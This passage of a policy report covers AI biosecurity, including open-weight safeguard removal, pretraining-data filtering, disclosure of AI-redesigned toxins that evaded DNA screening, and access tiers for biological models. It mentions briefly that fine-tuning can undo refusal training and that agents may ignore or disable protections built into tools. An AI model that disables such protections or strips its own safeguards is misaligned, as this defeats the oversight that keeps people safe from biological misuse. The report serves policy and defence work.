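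Trusted access also depends on keeping records. The platform in the first case used a service that retained no data, which made its activity harder to see. Legitimate drug companies also want services that retain no data, to protect their trade secrets. OpenAI does not automatically offer this with GPT-Rosalind, so a customer may have to choose between better help with biology and greater privacy.

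### Why open-weight release is different

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, an outside filter or a log that the developer can read. Refusal training stays in the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can undo it with further training. The developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

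Open models also weaken the effect of other companies' refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of BioTIER's risky prompts, and Marshall and colleagues calculated that adding five more models would raise the share answered by only 2.3 percentage points. A user would therefore gain little from trying more models. Only ten of the 398 prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models. A careful developer's refusals mainly protect knowledge that its model has and permissive models lack, and the amount of such knowledge shrinks as open models improve.

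Open release benefits biologists because a laboratory can keep confidential data on its own computers and no company can suspend its access to the model. But a developer has to decide whether the model would still be acceptable without any safeguards, because some users will remove them.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers estimated the worst-case risk by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and giving it web browsing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting model still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High capability threshold, and it added only slightly to what existing open models could do.

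That is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses, but its value depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model that fell short of o3 could still know a lot of virology. Reflection AI also relied on comparison with other open models for Beam, but under that approach each release raises the baseline for the next. Comparing against models from a fixed year would prevent this.

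### Filtering the training data

The most promising safeguard for an open-weight model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Developers run classifiers or keyword searches over the text and remove documents on subjects such as weapons or pathogen engineering. This filtering has to happen before training, so a company that gets a worrying result from a finished model must retrain it or try unlearning, which aims to erase selected knowledge. The Forum warns that users can often reverse unlearning with modest effort.

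The effects of filtering training data appear to last longer. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

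Filtering had a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut a model's margin over random guessing on harmful knowledge by about a third, without a noticeable loss of useful abilities. The results suggest that filtering can work, but that its effect depends on the filter, the data and the test.

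Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones. A more capable model might work out missing facts from the harmless biology that remains, which is one of the Forum's main concerns. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover some of what the filter removed, if it can find the information.

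Filtering also withholds knowledge from every user, including scientists working on vaccines. A company that wanted to combine filtering with trusted access would need a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted biologists, and would have to pay for at least part of the training twice. The choice is harder for developers of biological models, because their users study the very virus sequences the developers might exclude.

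## Sharing findings without spreading dangerous knowledge

Other developers need to know when a company discovers a way past its own biological filters, because the same method may work on their models. If an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous help, governments and other scientists will want to check the result. But publishing either finding in full could help an attacker.

Both findings are information hazards, because they are true and could help someone cause harm. The hazard depends on how much the information adds to what people can already find or do, so a textbook fact about a deadly virus hardly counts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) also describes attention hazards, in which a report with no dangerous details can still draw people's attention to a kind of misuse they had not thought of.

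Software security has an established way of handling such findings. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately. The maker writes a repair, called a patch, and sends it to users before the researcher publishes the flaw. Many researchers say they will publish after a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maker cannot ignore them. A flaw that defenders do not yet know about is called a zero day, because they have had no days to prepare for it.

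For a specific weakness in a model, the Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing the details more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. This practice suits biological findings about something a company can repair, such as a filter on a model. It works badly when no repair exists. Nobody can patch the human immune system or recall an open-weight model, so publication may never become safe.

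### The agreement between AI companies

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. Their lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year working out what the agreement could cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and the full text is not public.

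Members may share information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and about threats, such as signs that a group is trying to steal or manipulate a model. They may also share information about "capabilities of concern", including abilities that could help someone develop a biological weapon. A company that saw a model's virology score jump during training could therefore warn the others before it released anything.

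The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for information members receive, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. A member that learned how a rival's model had become better at biology could use the information to write a harder test, but not to improve its own product. The Forum's public documents do not explain how anyone would detect a breach of that rule.

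They also reveal little about how much members use the agreement. The Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. By February 2026 members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not say how many warnings members had shared or give a biological example of one company's warning leading another to fix something. The claim may well be true, since every member has an interest in hearing about jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot verify it.

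The most specific result for biology is a set of guidance documents and test data on dual-use prompts. These could be valuable because companies now differ widely in which prompts their models refuse, as the BioTIER refusal rates show.

The agreement leaves out many organisations that might need a warning. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although the Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. DNA makers are also outside the agreement. If an AI company banned a user who had repeatedly asked for help with a toxin, and the user ordered DNA the following week, the DNA maker would have no warning. The Forum has suggested that AI developers share intelligence about misuse with DNA makers, but passing on a customer's name would raise privacy problems that a warning about a general pattern would not.

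### How Microsoft disclosed a flaw in DNA screening

The fullest public example of a biological disclosure began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Makers of custom DNA use software to compare each order with known hazardous sequences. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer to see whether the screening software would still recognise it.

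Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test this, and thousands of redesigned versions passed their checks. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies writes screening software, ran 10,000 versions through it and caught almost none. A White House biosecurity official who read the first write-up advised Horvitz not to distribute it. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity lead called the result the first zero day for AI and biosecurity.

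The researchers then had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's security executives advised on how their field handles zero days, and the group set up an emergency response team like those that deal with software flaws. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the group saw little risk in including anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This rule is a sensible way to limit harm because it confines the secret to people who would gain little from it.

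For about ten months the group worked in confidence. Developers of screening software wrote patches, and Microsoft's scientists tested them on new redesigned sequences. The tests had to cover more than ricin, because a patch might catch versions of one toxin and miss everything else. The final test set was based on 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. It contained more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

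In July 2024 the group disclosed the flaw and the patches together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA makers that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. This allowed members to act on the warning at once. A public preprint followed in December 2024. The journal *Science* published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025, two years after the discovery.

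Before the repair, detection varied widely between tools, and some flagged barely any of the variants most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the tools detected an average of 97% of those variants after the repair. The researchers used computer predictions to decide which variants were likely to work. Nobody made any of them in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the variants, detected or missed, would be toxic.

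The figure also describes the software rather than the whole market, since DNA makers benefit from the patch only if they install it, and some do not screen at all. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is still voluntary and that standards differ between providers.

The result is also becoming outdated. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium, said in 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the study about every six months. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, expects screening to become harder as AI produces proteins that look less like natural ones. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum cited newer tests in which upgraded screening tools detected "some" AI-redesigned sequences, a much weaker claim than the study's 97%.

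### Letting scientists see the withheld data

Once the patches were in place, the researchers had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some thought that nobody should ever share this kind of information because misuse could be catastrophic, while others argued that nobody could build defences without it.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Its reviewers asked for some of the details the researchers had held back, so the researchers had to decide whether to disclose them. The reviewers had good reason to ask, because readers who can't repeat an experiment have to trust the people who did it, and a weak study can look much like a strong one when both leave out the data.

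The researchers responded by asking whether publishing each item would make an attacker's work easier, given that the AI tools were already freely available. They judged that much of the material would not, and the *Science* paper contains considerably more than the preprint. Alexanian recalls that some protein designers found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI because it contained data. Caution about information hazards may therefore have weakened the case for taking the risk seriously.

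The remaining material went into three tiers, in increasing order of sensitivity: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with their screening results, and the software. IBBIS controls access to all three through a procedure described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. A scientist states their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. If IBBIS refuses an application, it gives its reasons, and the applicant can contest them.

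Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, modelled on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

Journals had no such arrangement during the H5N1 dispute. The American Society for Microbiology, a major journal publisher, later set up a committee to give dual-use papers extra review. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told a National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Tiered access gives a journal another option when changes to the text are not enough.

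The weak point of the IBBIS scheme is its limited independence. Alexanian is a co-author of the paper, and Microsoft pays for the programme. A scientist who suspects that the 97% figure is wrong must apply to an organisation that helped to produce it, and sign terms that may limit what they can say. Written reasons for refusals reduce this problem. A reviewing committee with no ties to the authors, and a guaranteed right to publish criticism that contains no hazardous detail, would reduce it further.

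### What published test results leave out

AI companies make similar choices whenever they publish a system card or a risk report. The Frontier Model Forum's members have discussed which parts of a biological evaluation to share with which audience. Their proposal has three tiers, and each lets its audience check different things.

| Audience | What it should receive | What it could then check |
| --- | --- | --- |
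| The public | The question, type of test, models, participants' expertise, main results and limitations | Whether the conclusion follows from the main results; scores on public tests |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and results, techniques for improving the model's performance | Whether the test was hard enough and the testers got the model's best work |
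| The developer and others who must act | Specific ways to exploit a model, private test questions, training data | Whether a particular weakness is real and the repair works |

The most disputed item is how testers got the model to do its best, which readers need to know to interpret a low score. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish these techniques, but others feared that attackers would copy them. As a compromise, a company could publish the number of hours its testers spent and the general kinds of tools they used.

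The results can also change what a company publishes. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The public relies on such a claim, and details of a test the model failed are less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for any single model, but it means the public will see less evidence as models become more dangerous.

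By that standard, Anthropic should be particularly open about its claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The company should state what feasibility score would have changed its decision. An attacker would learn nothing useful from that score, so information hazards cannot justify leaving it out.

Anyone can check some of the results in a system card by repeating the public tests on the released model, though the model may refuse to answer. Reports from evaluators who tested a model with its filters off, such as SecureBio's on GPT-5.5, are a better check. But readers have to trust the company's account of its private tests, red-teaming and trials with people.

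Readers may also want to know whether a company kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that readers cannot easily tell a sensible revision of a company's safety framework from a weaker commitment unless the company publishes a log of changes, with reasons.

Outside readers cannot detect some errors, however carefully they read. No reader of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could have discovered that the company's biological filters did not cover contractor platforms, and the correction came only when Anthropic disclosed the gap itself.

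### Obstacles to sharing, and proposals for removing them

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on. They can usually warn one another about a jailbreak, but a joint decision to hold back every model above a certain virology score might look like an agreement to restrict supply. The Forum's members deal with this by keeping their agreement narrow and its permitted uses specific, but the Forum also wants clearer legal protection for sharing. Congress passed a law in 2015 that protected companies from antitrust and liability claims when they shared information about cybersecurity threats. A similar law for biological risks would need tight limits, or large developers could use safety as an excuse to coordinate against smaller ones.

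Companies also worry that telling other developers about a near miss could legally oblige them to file an incident report, and the Forum argues that this would make them share less. It wants the law to separate serious incidents, which companies must report, from early warnings, which they may share freely. The argument has some force, but it comes from an industry body whose members would decide which warnings to share. A regulator could address the concern by promising not to penalise a company for the contents of an early warning, while still requiring reports of serious incidents.

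Trade secrets can be hard to separate from hazardous information because the same material may be both. A private set of biology questions, for example, may be expensive to produce and dangerous to publish, and the Forum gives both misuse and commercial reasons for keeping training data private. Companies could mark each redaction with its reason. Anthropic's policy sometimes requires an outside reviewer with access to the full text, and such a reviewer could confirm that the reasons are honest.

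Classification can stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. Microsoft's researchers were free to take their finding to DNA makers in ten countries. If a government laboratory had made the same discovery and classified it, officials could not have told most of those companies' staff. Governments could give security clearances to a few people at each important company in advance, and write a version of each warning that explains what to fix without revealing the underlying intelligence.

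Evaluators also face legal risks. To test a model's safeguards, they must make requests that a developer's terms of service may forbid, and they may end up storing answers that would be dangerous if the wrong people got them. American export rules can also treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States. Software researchers have faced similar problems, and Alexanian mentions people who say companies mistreated them when they tried to report flaws in pacemakers responsibly.

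It would help to have a safe harbour, a written promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules for storing and reporting what they find. A developer can make this promise for breaches of its own terms, but only a government can make it for breaches of export or weapons law. The rules would have to be stricter than those for software testing because an attacker could pose as a tester. Anthropic acknowledged this risk after the gap on its contractor platforms.

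Nobody still has the job of receiving biosecurity findings about AI from anyone who makes them. Horvitz reached the White House through existing work with its science office and approached the DNA makers through their top executives. A graduate student with the same result would have had no obvious place to send it. The Forum serves its members, the gene synthesis consortium serves DNA makers, and CAISI works with developers that have signed agreements. A finding about a model that helps people evade DNA screening would concern all three.

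Alexanian wants IBBIS to help build a channel through which AI developers can give the people who must respond a warning before a paper comes out. It would need experts who can judge a hazard quickly and an up-to-date list of whom to warn. The experts would also need to agree on what counts as hazardous, and Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the field lacks a shared vocabulary and formal norms for deciding this. Whoever runs the channel would have to keep many reports secret, and that secrecy could hide slow or careless work. They could still publish how many reports they received, how many led to a fix and how long each fix took, because these numbers would not help an attacker.

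## Rules scientists set for biological AI models

A chatbot can decline a dangerous request because the user has to put it into words, but most biological models have no chat interface. Chan and colleagues explain that such models cannot refuse requests because they cannot detect what the user intends. Their safety depends instead on their training data, who can obtain them and whether anyone monitors their use.

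Developers often release biological models with open weights, after which they can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Many of these models come from universities, where scientists share code and models so that others can check and extend their work. Openness also lets laboratories with little money use the best tools. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological models.

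Rules written for chatbots can miss biological AI models. Some policymakers want developers to report any model trained with a very large amount of computing power, because computing power is a good guide to what a chatbot can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that nobody knows whether it is as good a guide for biological tools. A small model trained on rare data about one family of viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained without any virus data.

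### How many tools cause concern

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published their Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Their researchers first counted the tools and found 1,107 in 76 countries. Developers had released almost as many of these in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

The researchers then chose 57 leading tools for detailed assessment. They used a rubric that divides tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and lists ways someone could misuse each kind. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern.

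That is 23% of the tools assessed. The researchers picked the most advanced tools, so the figure does not apply to biological tools in general. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse and does not mean that anyone has misused it.

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools of greatest concern (61.5%) were fully open-source, and that 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open component. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. With only 57 tools, they could have missed a weak correlation, but they would probably have found one if developers had routinely kept their riskiest tools closed.

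An index like this goes out of date quickly. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) called for structured monitoring, and RAND has since set up the Risk Index Observatory as a successor.

### Codes of conduct

Protein designers were the first builders of biological models to write rules for themselves. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a statement published the following March. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that the early signatories were more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries.

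By April 2025, 186 people had signed. They include the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry; the Harvard geneticist George Church; and scientists at Peking University and Westlake University in China. GeekWire noted that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, but two appear on the later list.

The statement contains ten commitments. Signatories promise to evaluate their software continuously and to reduce "all meaningful safety and security risks". They can do this by testing a system before release, fixing the problems they find, and limiting its release if they cannot fix the risks. They promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate industry-standard screening, and to help improve that screening. The reasoning is that a protein designed on a computer cannot cause harm until someone makes it. Signatories also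 agree to report concerning research and to review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings.

The DNA promise is stronger than the evaluation promise because it is specific. A university could check its laboratories' invoices to see whether they bought from suppliers that screen orders. The evaluation promise lets each scientist decide which tests to run and which risks are "meaningful". The statement also treats openness as the default when deciding whether to release a model, and warns against using risk as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". A scientist could therefore sign it, judge every model safe and release them all. The statement sets no penalty for breaking a promise and assigns nobody to check compliance.

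The signatories suggest that journals could strengthen the DNA promise by requiring screened DNA as a condition of publication. The protein designers' promises probably need backing from a funder or journal to last, as the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s did.

Most of the follow-up has been meetings and advice. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community that develops protein-design software, drew on two conference discussions and a survey of its members for a comment to the US government on the safety of chemical and biological models. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out the actions that a January 2025 workshop recommended for scientists, policymakers and funders, which include improving how DNA screening handles AI designs. Two signatories, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, led Microsoft's study of that problem. The study is the best example of the promised work on screening, although it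 began before the statement existed.

The promise on evaluation has produced fewer visible results. Bettelheim and Owens cite a 2026 warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. The warning covers the whole field, so it does not show that signatories broke their promise. But pre-release testing had not become normal practice two years after the statement.

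China's best-known contribution, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, is older and broader. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, completed the guidelines in 2021. They grew out of a Chinese proposal for a code of conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Under the ten principles, scientists and institutions should consider possible misuse throughout a project, including when they publish, and train students to do the same.

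The Tianjin guidelines are voluntary, and institutions are meant to adapt them into their own codes. They predate the current generation of biological models and do not cover how to test one or when to withhold it. Their main value for AI is diplomatic, because Chinese and American scientists have already agreed in principle that researchers are responsible for foreseeable misuse of their work, and a future agreement on models could build on that.

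### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers went beyond a code of conduct and restricted their models' training data. Evo 2's developers trained the DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for its protein model ESM3.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when virus data was excluded from its training. Evo 2, which had a similar exclusion, did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect people. Both models could still do other biology, so the exclusions mostly hurt virologists, including those who work on vaccines. Later training can restore at least some of the missing ability, which makes exclusion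 a weaker safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

The developers also had to guess which data to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk. One laboratory may therefore exclude data on all viruses while another excludes none, and both can believe they acted responsibly.

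Evo 2's makers left bacteria-infecting viruses in the model's training data, which allowed a Stanford team to carry out the best-known experiment in AI genome design. The team used Evo and Evo 2 to design 16 working viruses modelled on ΦX174, a small virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and that biologists have studied for decades.

The team's precautions were mainly in its choice of models, virus and bacteria. The underlying models had not been trained on viruses that infect people or other animals. The starting virus attacks only bacteria, and the team grew its designs in harmless laboratory strains. These choices made an accident very unlikely to hurt anyone. The result still showed other people that AI can design a working viral genome, although Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the designs stayed within a narrow range of known sequences.

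The experiment also tested a conclusion the National Academies had published six months earlier, in March 2025. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that AI tools could design fairly simple structures, such as toxins, and might help to modify known pathogens, but could not design a new virus from scratch. The Stanford viruses challenged that conclusion but did not overturn it, because the team started from a known virus with one of the smallest genomes in biology, and a virus that spreads between people has to do much more than infect a bacterium in a dish.

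According to the National Academies report, the limit exists because the rules that connect a genome to an organism's behaviour are mostly unknown, so a model has to learn them from large sets of measurements. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the relevant chapter, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structure. On this view, new data are the earliest sign that a new ability is coming. If that is right, preventing a dangerous ability means paying attention to the data before anyone trains a model on them.

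### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published in *Science* in February, covers data that connect a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes immunity. According to the paper's abstract, more than 100 researchers endorsed a more general appeal after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework, but the number is not evidence of support for each rule.

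The companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | New data it would cover | Main condition for access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General features of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
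| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Variants with enhanced traits, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

If a laboratory planned to measure traits of a virus that infects people, its lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from a new Pathogen Data Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal the outcome to an independent body. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment.

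At the top two levels, the data then go into a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that outside scientists can use without taking the data away. An approved scientist sends in code, the system runs it, and someone checks the results before they leave. Health researchers already do this with patient records in England, through OpenSAFELY, and the United States built a similar system for COVID-19 records. Neither was designed for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power. A scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to leave the model's weights inside the environment.

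The rules would apply to all research, including privately funded work, which is now largely outside American oversight. This would take an act of Congress, but Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH could start with rules for its own grantees if Congress is slow to act.

The proposal gives no percentage for the data affected, but says that BDL-0 would hold the vast majority of biological data. That is surely true of biology as a whole but less true of virology, because BDL-1 as drafted includes ordinary genome sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants. For example, a plant scientist who sequences a tomato virus would have to put the result behind a login. Dropping BDL-1, or limiting it to very large collections, would make the proposal narrower and easier to defend.

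The rules would also apply only to future data. Nobody can recall sequences that are already on thousands of computers, so the proposal can slow the growth of dangerous abilities but cannot remove those that existing data support. How much this matters depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' untested assumption that data on traits are especially important. They think cells are too complicated for a model to work out a virus's behaviour from its genome alone, but acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do using only sequences. If larger models get better at this, the public archives may contain most of the data that matter, and the levels would need redrawing. Training the same model with and without each kind of data would help to settle the question, and it would be sensible to do this before writing the levels into law.

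### Managed access to the tools

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) pairs the data proposal with an NTI proposal for the finished tools. To develop the NTI proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers, funders and other experts, then tested a draft at a workshop in September 2025. Their framework takes into account how risky a tool is and how much of it the user would get. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its protections and pass it on, but someone who uses it through an API, an online connection to a model on the host's computers, can't do either.

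| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
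| 4, high | Learned from high-risk pathogens and new laboratory results | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

The checks become stricter with each level. At level 2 the host might confirm an institutional email address. At level 3 it might hold a video call and look up the applicant's publications, and at level 4 it would also verify the project, for example by asking for grant documents. Companies already do some of this for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind gives anyone online access to a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users.

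The framework would change more than its mild wording suggests. Evo 2, which anyone can download, closely resembles the example for level 2, so its developers would have had to check who was requesting it. An email check would not stop a determined attacker with a university account, but it would leave a record and end anonymous downloading. Anonymous downloading is also Pannu's main complaint about pathogen data.

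Carter and Butchello hope that developers will assess their tools with biosecurity experts, but recognise that many have no access to them. The weak point of the rules is that these developers must then judge for themselves whether a tool is too dangerous to release openly, even though open release would bring them citations. Small laboratories also lose staff often, and may struggle to keep checking users for years after a project ends. Shared platforms would help, and the framework recommends that funders pay for them. NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks* goes further and recommends that funders consider biosecurity when they decide which models to support. Few academic models are built without a grant, so this may be the most practical way to get developers to follow any of these rules.

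### Objections from open science and global equity

Scientists check one another's work by repeating it, which requires the data and the model. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that a secure environment lets qualified people run the same analysis. Carter and Butchello want hosts to treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access. These answers work for a sceptic with a university post, but less well for an outsider who does not yet know which result to doubt, because people often find errors by browsing freely through data.

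Delay is a more serious problem in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world needed viral sequences within days. The data proposal would lift its restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But sharing may be most useful before anyone has declared an outbreak, and the data health officials most need then, on how a new virus spreads, are also the data the proposal is most meant to protect. An exemption that began automatically and was reviewed afterwards would be safer than one that needed a committee's approval first.

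Scientists also have reason to distrust access committees. NIH's committees for human genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that they could rarely appeal. The data proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals to address these problems. Both will cost money, and the deadlines will help little if committees can meet them by refusing requests.

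Some people think biological data are already too hard to get. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American data sit in separate systems that do not work together, which harms science and security. Judd still proposes managed access. A new system could control access and also make data easier to use if it standardised the data, as Bloomfield and colleagues hope it will. Scientists might be more willing to accept a login if it gave them data in a consistent format.

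The equity objection is harder to answer. Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at famous institutions. A researcher at a new institute in a poor country may have few publications and an ordinary email account, and can look like an impostor. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not software, to review applications. According to the framework, open release also helps only people with the computers and skills to run a model. A free online version could reach more scientists than a download, provided someone pays to keep it running.

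That reply covers the tools better than the data. Many dangerous viruses circulate in poorer countries, whose laboratories collect the samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization, objecting that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A country that had to apply to use data it had sent to an American system might well stop sharing too. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They want Congress to pay to build a secure platform for small laboratories, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. They do not say who would pay for laboratories in poorer countries.

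### When agents use the tools

The codes, data levels and access rules are all based on the assumption that people can judge a biological tool by what a biologist can do with it. On 31 July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that judging tools this way may no longer be enough. RAND's tests of tool selection and use suggest that a general-purpose agent can now operate such tools for its user. Together, the agent and the tool may be able to do things that testing each one separately would not reveal.

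An agent can add to the danger by doing the awkward technical work that keeps novices from using many of these tools. It could also pass the output of one tool to the next, so a chain of tools might deserve a high rating even if each tool deserved a low one. The Forum also warns that combining agents with these tools could help experts develop more advanced threats than they could otherwise.

The Forum also warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open software, or help restore an ability that a developer had removed. A university would then gain less from carefully vetting its users. The Forum does not report a case in which an agent reproduced a dangerous tool, but writing scientific software from a published description is close to what coding agents already do well.

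If the Forum is right, controls on data should hold up better than controls on tools, because an agent can rewrite a program but cannot recreate unpublished laboratory measurements. This strengthens the case for the upper levels of the data proposal and weakens the case for relying on the managed-access framework alone, although a log of who used the original tool would still help investigators.

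The Forum wants developers to test agents and tools together, and to check whether an agent can reconstruct a deliberately restricted tool. It also wants them to monitor the agent's actions, since a single harmless-looking message may give no sign of a long series of program runs. Protections inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, because experiments suggest that an agent may ignore or disable them. For riskier work, the Forum suggests extra authorisation and human review.

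These are reasonable requests, but they leave open who is responsible. The Forum says that AI companies are not in a position to monitor the whole range of biological tools. A university that has released a tool cannot see what agents do with it either. Only the company running the agent can see both the request and the tool, so it should have most of the duty to intervene, but an open-weight agent has no such company.

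Some scientists would prefer to keep biological models separate from AI agents. Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts see the future in systems built for one research purpose, like AlphaFold, that do not plan or act on their own. A laboratory can choose to keep its own model separate, but anyone who downloads the model can connect it to an agent.

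## From voluntary commitments to law

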